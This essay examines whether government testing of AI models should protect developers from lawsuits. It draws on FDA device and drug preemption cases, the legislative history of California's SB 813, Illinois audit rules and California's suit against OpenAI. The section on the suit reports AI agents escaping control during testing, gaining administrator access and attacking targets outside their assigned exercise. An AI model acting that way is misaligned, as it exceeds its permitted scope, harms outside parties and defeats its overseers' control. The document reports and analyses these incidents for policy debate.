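Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 when her pacemaker failed, and she sued its maker, Medtronic, blaming a faulty wire. The FDA had cleared the wire after checking whether it was substantially equivalent to devices on the market before 1976, a type of review that took 20 hours on average. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her claims proceed. The FDA had compared the wire with older ones without deciding whether any of them were safe, so it had not required a particular design that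 a verdict could contradict. The Court also noted that the FDA had told Medtronic not to treat the clearance as an endorsement of the wire's safety.

In 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The FDA had given the device full premarket approval, which required a review averaging about 1,200 hours. FDA staff examined the design, manufacturing, labelling and clinical evidence, and weighed the likely benefits against the risks. After approval, Medtronic needed permission to change anything that affected safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a verdict against the device's design or label would add a state requirement to the federal ones, so Riegel's claims failed. He might have lost anyway, because his doctor had inflated the balloon beyond the pressure on the label, but no jury considered that.

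The FDA's full approval review, which protected makers from lawsuits, took 60 times as long as its review comparing a new device with one already on the market, and few devices went through it. In 2005 the FDA gave full approval to 32 devices and cleared 3,148 through the comparison review, so only about 1% of that year's new devices gained this protection.

Depth of review explains the difference between the two device cases, but not the outcome for drugs. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after a clinician injected the nausea drug Phenergan and it entered an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not rule out the method of injection. The FDA reviews new drugs at least as thoroughly as devices, yet in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Vermont jury's award to her. Congress had never passed a preemption clause for prescription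 drugs like the one for devices. The FDA's rules also allowed the maker to strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, so Wyeth could have obeyed both the FDA and Vermont law.

Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court blocked similar claims against makers of generic drugs because they have to copy the brand-name label and, unlike brand-name makers, cannot add a warning of their own. A patient could therefore sue over the warnings on a brand-name pill but generally not over those on an identical generic, even though the same official review lay behind both.

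By these standards, a government test gives an AI developer very little protection today. Congress has not made CAISI testing a condition of release, and CAISI does not require any design that a verdict could contradict. Developers can also change a tested model at any time, as Anthropic did when it added a new check to Fable 5. AISI belongs to a foreign government, so its tests could not override American state law, however thorough they were. A tested model is therefore in much the same legal position as Lohr's pacemaker, and in both cases the government reviewer warned that its work was not an endorsement.

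Stricter review would strengthen the case for preemption. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and a power to block unsafe models. If Congress adopted that plan and added a preemption clause like the one for devices, developers could argue that federal approval settled whether a model was safe. People who want tougher testing may have to decide whether they would accept giving developers that argument.

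### After Riegel

After *Riegel*, a patient can still bring one kind of claim, for breach of a state duty that matches a federal one, for instance if the maker departed from the design that the FDA approved. Such a breach is hard for a patient to discover because much of the evidence is in the company's files, and a court may dismiss the claim before the patient has any right to see them.

In 2007, Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis wires, which connected defibrillators to the heart, because some were fracturing. A federal judge in Minnesota nonetheless dismissed patients' claims in January 2009 because of *Riegel*. Despite that ruling, Medtronic later agreed to pay $268 million to settle the litigation.

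In an earlier case, *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients claimed that a consultant had deceived the FDA to get bone screws cleared. The Supreme Court held that policing fraud on the FDA was the agency's job, so the patients could not sue on that ground.

*Riegel*'s effect on safety is hard to measure. A study could compare fully approved devices with those cleared as similar to existing ones, before and after 2008. But the FDA's injury data depend on people sending in reports, and lawsuits prompt some of them. If *Riegel* discouraged lawsuits, approved devices could look safer afterwards even if makers had become less careful.

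In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers studied a change in the opposite direction. The FDA has moved some types of medical device to a less demanding level of review, which can also expose their makers to more litigation. Rogers compared these types with others that the FDA had not moved. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not measurably increase, and for some types they fell significantly. He suggests that makers paid more attention to safety because people could sue them more easily.

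The bias in the injury data makes this result more convincing, because extra lawsuits should have produced extra reports, and Rogers found fewer. But lighter review also brought in new firms and new designs, which may have been safer for other reasons, so the study can't isolate the effect of lawsuits. It does show that less official review need not mean more injuries when makers can still be sued.

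### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

In 2025 California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed using private certifiers, without a government test, to protect AI companies from lawsuits. His bill, SB 813, changed so much before it became law that descriptions from different months contradict each other.

| Version | Who would check the model or company | Who gained protection | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|
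| March 2025 | A private body approved by the attorney general | Anyone sued over a certified model | A full defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The same | Developers only | A presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A private body approved by a new state commission | Nobody | None |
| Signed, September 2026 | An auditor following a standard identified under the law | No particular party | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

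The bill's first version covered injuries and property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer unless they proved intentional misconduct. The committee pointed out that businesses would then have a reason not to examine a certified model, because knowledge of a danger might later help to prove intent. The law itself would then cause certification to crowd out other scrutiny.

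The committee also expected certifiers to compete by lowering their standards. Lizzeri found that competition can make certifiers more informative. That is less likely when certification brings a legal shield, because a lenient certificate protects a developer in court as well as a strict one. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself and told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations would qualify.

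McNerney agreed to replace the full defence with a presumption. An injured person could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This change greatly weakened the protection, because someone who sues for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless, and a presumption that gives way to contrary evidence adds only a little to that burden. The presumption would also not have protected a defendant against a claim of strict product liability, where the injured person need not prove carelessness, although courts have yet to settle when an AI model counts as a product.

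By January 2026, the bill's provisions, as listed in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), no longer included even the presumption. TechNet, a trade association that opposed the bill, then complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives". An Assembly committee added the sentence about relevance in July. Further amendments on 24 August removed the proposed commission and the provisions for state safety standards, according to BSA, a software industry group.

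Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes the surviving text, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces it in full. The text gives an audited developer no immunity and no presumption in its favor. In a suit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed under an identified standard counts as relevant evidence, which is close to the ordinary rule on compliance with standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider such evidence, so the provision mainly stops a judge from excluding an audit as irrelevant.

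The sentence refers to an audit having taken place, but not to what the auditor found or which side the audit should help, so a developer could cite a clean audit and an injured person could cite one that had warned of the fault that caused the harm. The standards do not exist yet, because state officials and working groups still have to identify them. A test by CAISI or AISI would not qualify just because a government ran it.

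The law disclaims any state endorsement of a model and does not require anyone to undergo an audit. Still, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (Mondaq, 2026), an article by lawyers, advises developers that an audit may give them "some protection" in court, though it calls the meaning of the clause unclear. It also advises investors to ask about faults that an auditor found but nobody fixed, which would increase scrutiny.

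### The auditors' register and the Illinois audits

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day to regulate the auditors. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit, which examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters, the public will be able to report misconduct by auditors through the register. Nine days after signing the law, Newsom ordered officials to open the register in 2027.

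Mondaq describes fairly strict rules on independence. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or accept a job where a financial interest would impair their judgement. They may not assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations, and the repairs needed.

The developer can still choose and pay its auditor. SB 813 creates an optional higher rank of auditor, the "independent verification organization", which may charge the company market rates but can't make its fee depend on the result. That forbids the most direct financial pressure, but an auditor that hopes for repeat business still has the same motive for leniency as the old pollution auditors in Gujarat.

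Illinois went further in July 2026 by making audits compulsory. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law, SB 315, applies to frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the rest of the law takes effect a year earlier, which gives developers time to prepare.

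The auditor must describe any material departures from the law, assess internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. State officials can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The penalties are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

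Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so an injured person cannot sue for a breach of the law itself. This limit does not give an audited developer a defence against an ordinary negligence claim. An audit report recording that the developer ignored safety rules could even help the injured person, if a court allowed access to it.

### Federal proposals

The most relevant federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The California Assembly committee's summary describes a federal centre that would evaluate AI systems and license private auditors. Large developers would have to hire one of these auditors twice a year, and the centre could refer problems to the US attorney general. The summary mentions no protection from lawsuits for developers that do well, though it covers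 only some of the draft's provisions.

Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give AI developers some immunity from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their models at work. The protection would depend on developers publishing technical information about the models, not on testing.

Congress could also override state AI laws for every developer, whether or not its models had been tested. That would reduce legal scrutiny, perhaps a great deal, but testing would not be the cause. Testing would matter only if developers who skipped a test or did badly on it lost the protection.

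### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state alleges that OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance and that its practices and statements about safety broke California's Unfair Competition Law.

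California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each user OpenAI misled, but the orders to change its practices may matter more than the fines.

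OpenAI does not appear to have cited government testing in its defence so far. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also cited the company's technical reports, independent investigations and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pusateri was speaking to reporters, and OpenAI's lawyers may argue something else in court. No judge has yet ruled on the claims.

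Government testing would be a weak defense against this suit, because Bonta objects to how OpenAI developed and tested experimental models inside the company, while pre-deployment tests cover a model that is nearly ready for the public. AISI's results might even help Bonta. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned exercise in some simulations, so if Astra later did the same to a real company, OpenAI could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen it. An adverse finding can therefore raise a developer's legal exposure if the injured party can obtain it, which would be much harder with a classified American assessment.

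The suit has already drawn attention to facts about OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. His office had served it with an investigative subpoena in October. IBTimes UK cautions that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also mentions access to non-public data from Australian government websites and agents that gained administrator-level control of OpenAI's systems.

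The Associated Press reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT. CAISI's tests for hacking and weapons have almost no bearing on those claims. A law that protected "tested" models from all lawsuits would block claims about dangers quite different from those the tests covered.

### What legal protection would buy

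Supporters of protection argue that voluntary review needs a reward. A developer that submits to a serious examination spends time and money, risks embarrassing findings and still faces the same lawsuits as a rival that refused. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* favoured the 2025 version of the bill because limited protection would encourage companies to cooperate without heavy regulation. TechNet's complaint about missing incentives suggests that removing the protection weakened the case for volunteering, though TechNet had also opposed the version that included it.

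The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the trust a certificate creates might be enough reward for developers to cooperate. But their cooperation would then depend on the audit making them look legitimate, and they would benefit as much from an audit that customers trust more than they should as from a good one.

A second argument is that an expert agency is better placed than a jury to judge a product. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Riegel* that a jury sees the person a device injured, but the patients who benefited from it are not in court. An agency can weigh both groups and set one rule for the whole country. This argument is persuasive when the agency has weighed benefits against harms, as the FDA did for the catheter in *Riegel*. AISI and CAISI measure certain dangers without deciding whether a model's benefits justify them, so a jury that disagreed with a developer would not be overruling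 any official judgement.

The main objection is that a review happens once, while lawsuits can address problems that appear later. In *Wyeth*, the Court observed that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that makers knew more about their products than it did. Lawsuits could reveal dangers the agency had missed. AI testers are in an even weaker position because they have days or weeks to examine a model that people will use in untested ways. The Judiciary Committee feared that certified developers would do the minimum needed to keep their certificates and stop looking for new risks.

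Lawsuits are a poor safeguard against the worst dangers, however. If a model helped someone cause an epidemic, the victims might never trace it to the developer, and no company could pay for the damage. Giving up lawsuits over such a catastrophe would therefore weaken deterrence less than giving up lawsuits over fraud or bad medical advice, where the harm is smaller and easier to trace. Lawsuits may also discourage candour. Bonta's complaint relies partly on what OpenAI itself reported, and other developers may conclude that it is safer to record and disclose less. A safe harbour for faults that a company finds and fixes itself would reduce this problem.

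A legislature could avoid some of the risks of broad protection by limiting a presumption of care to the dangers the testers examined and the version they saw, and by ending it when the developer changed the model or learned of a new fault. It would also need to let injured people show that the developer had misled the testers. Under *Buckman*, patients could not make that argument about a device. An AI developer has more opportunity to mislead testers than a device maker does, because it decides which version of the model to hand over and for how long.
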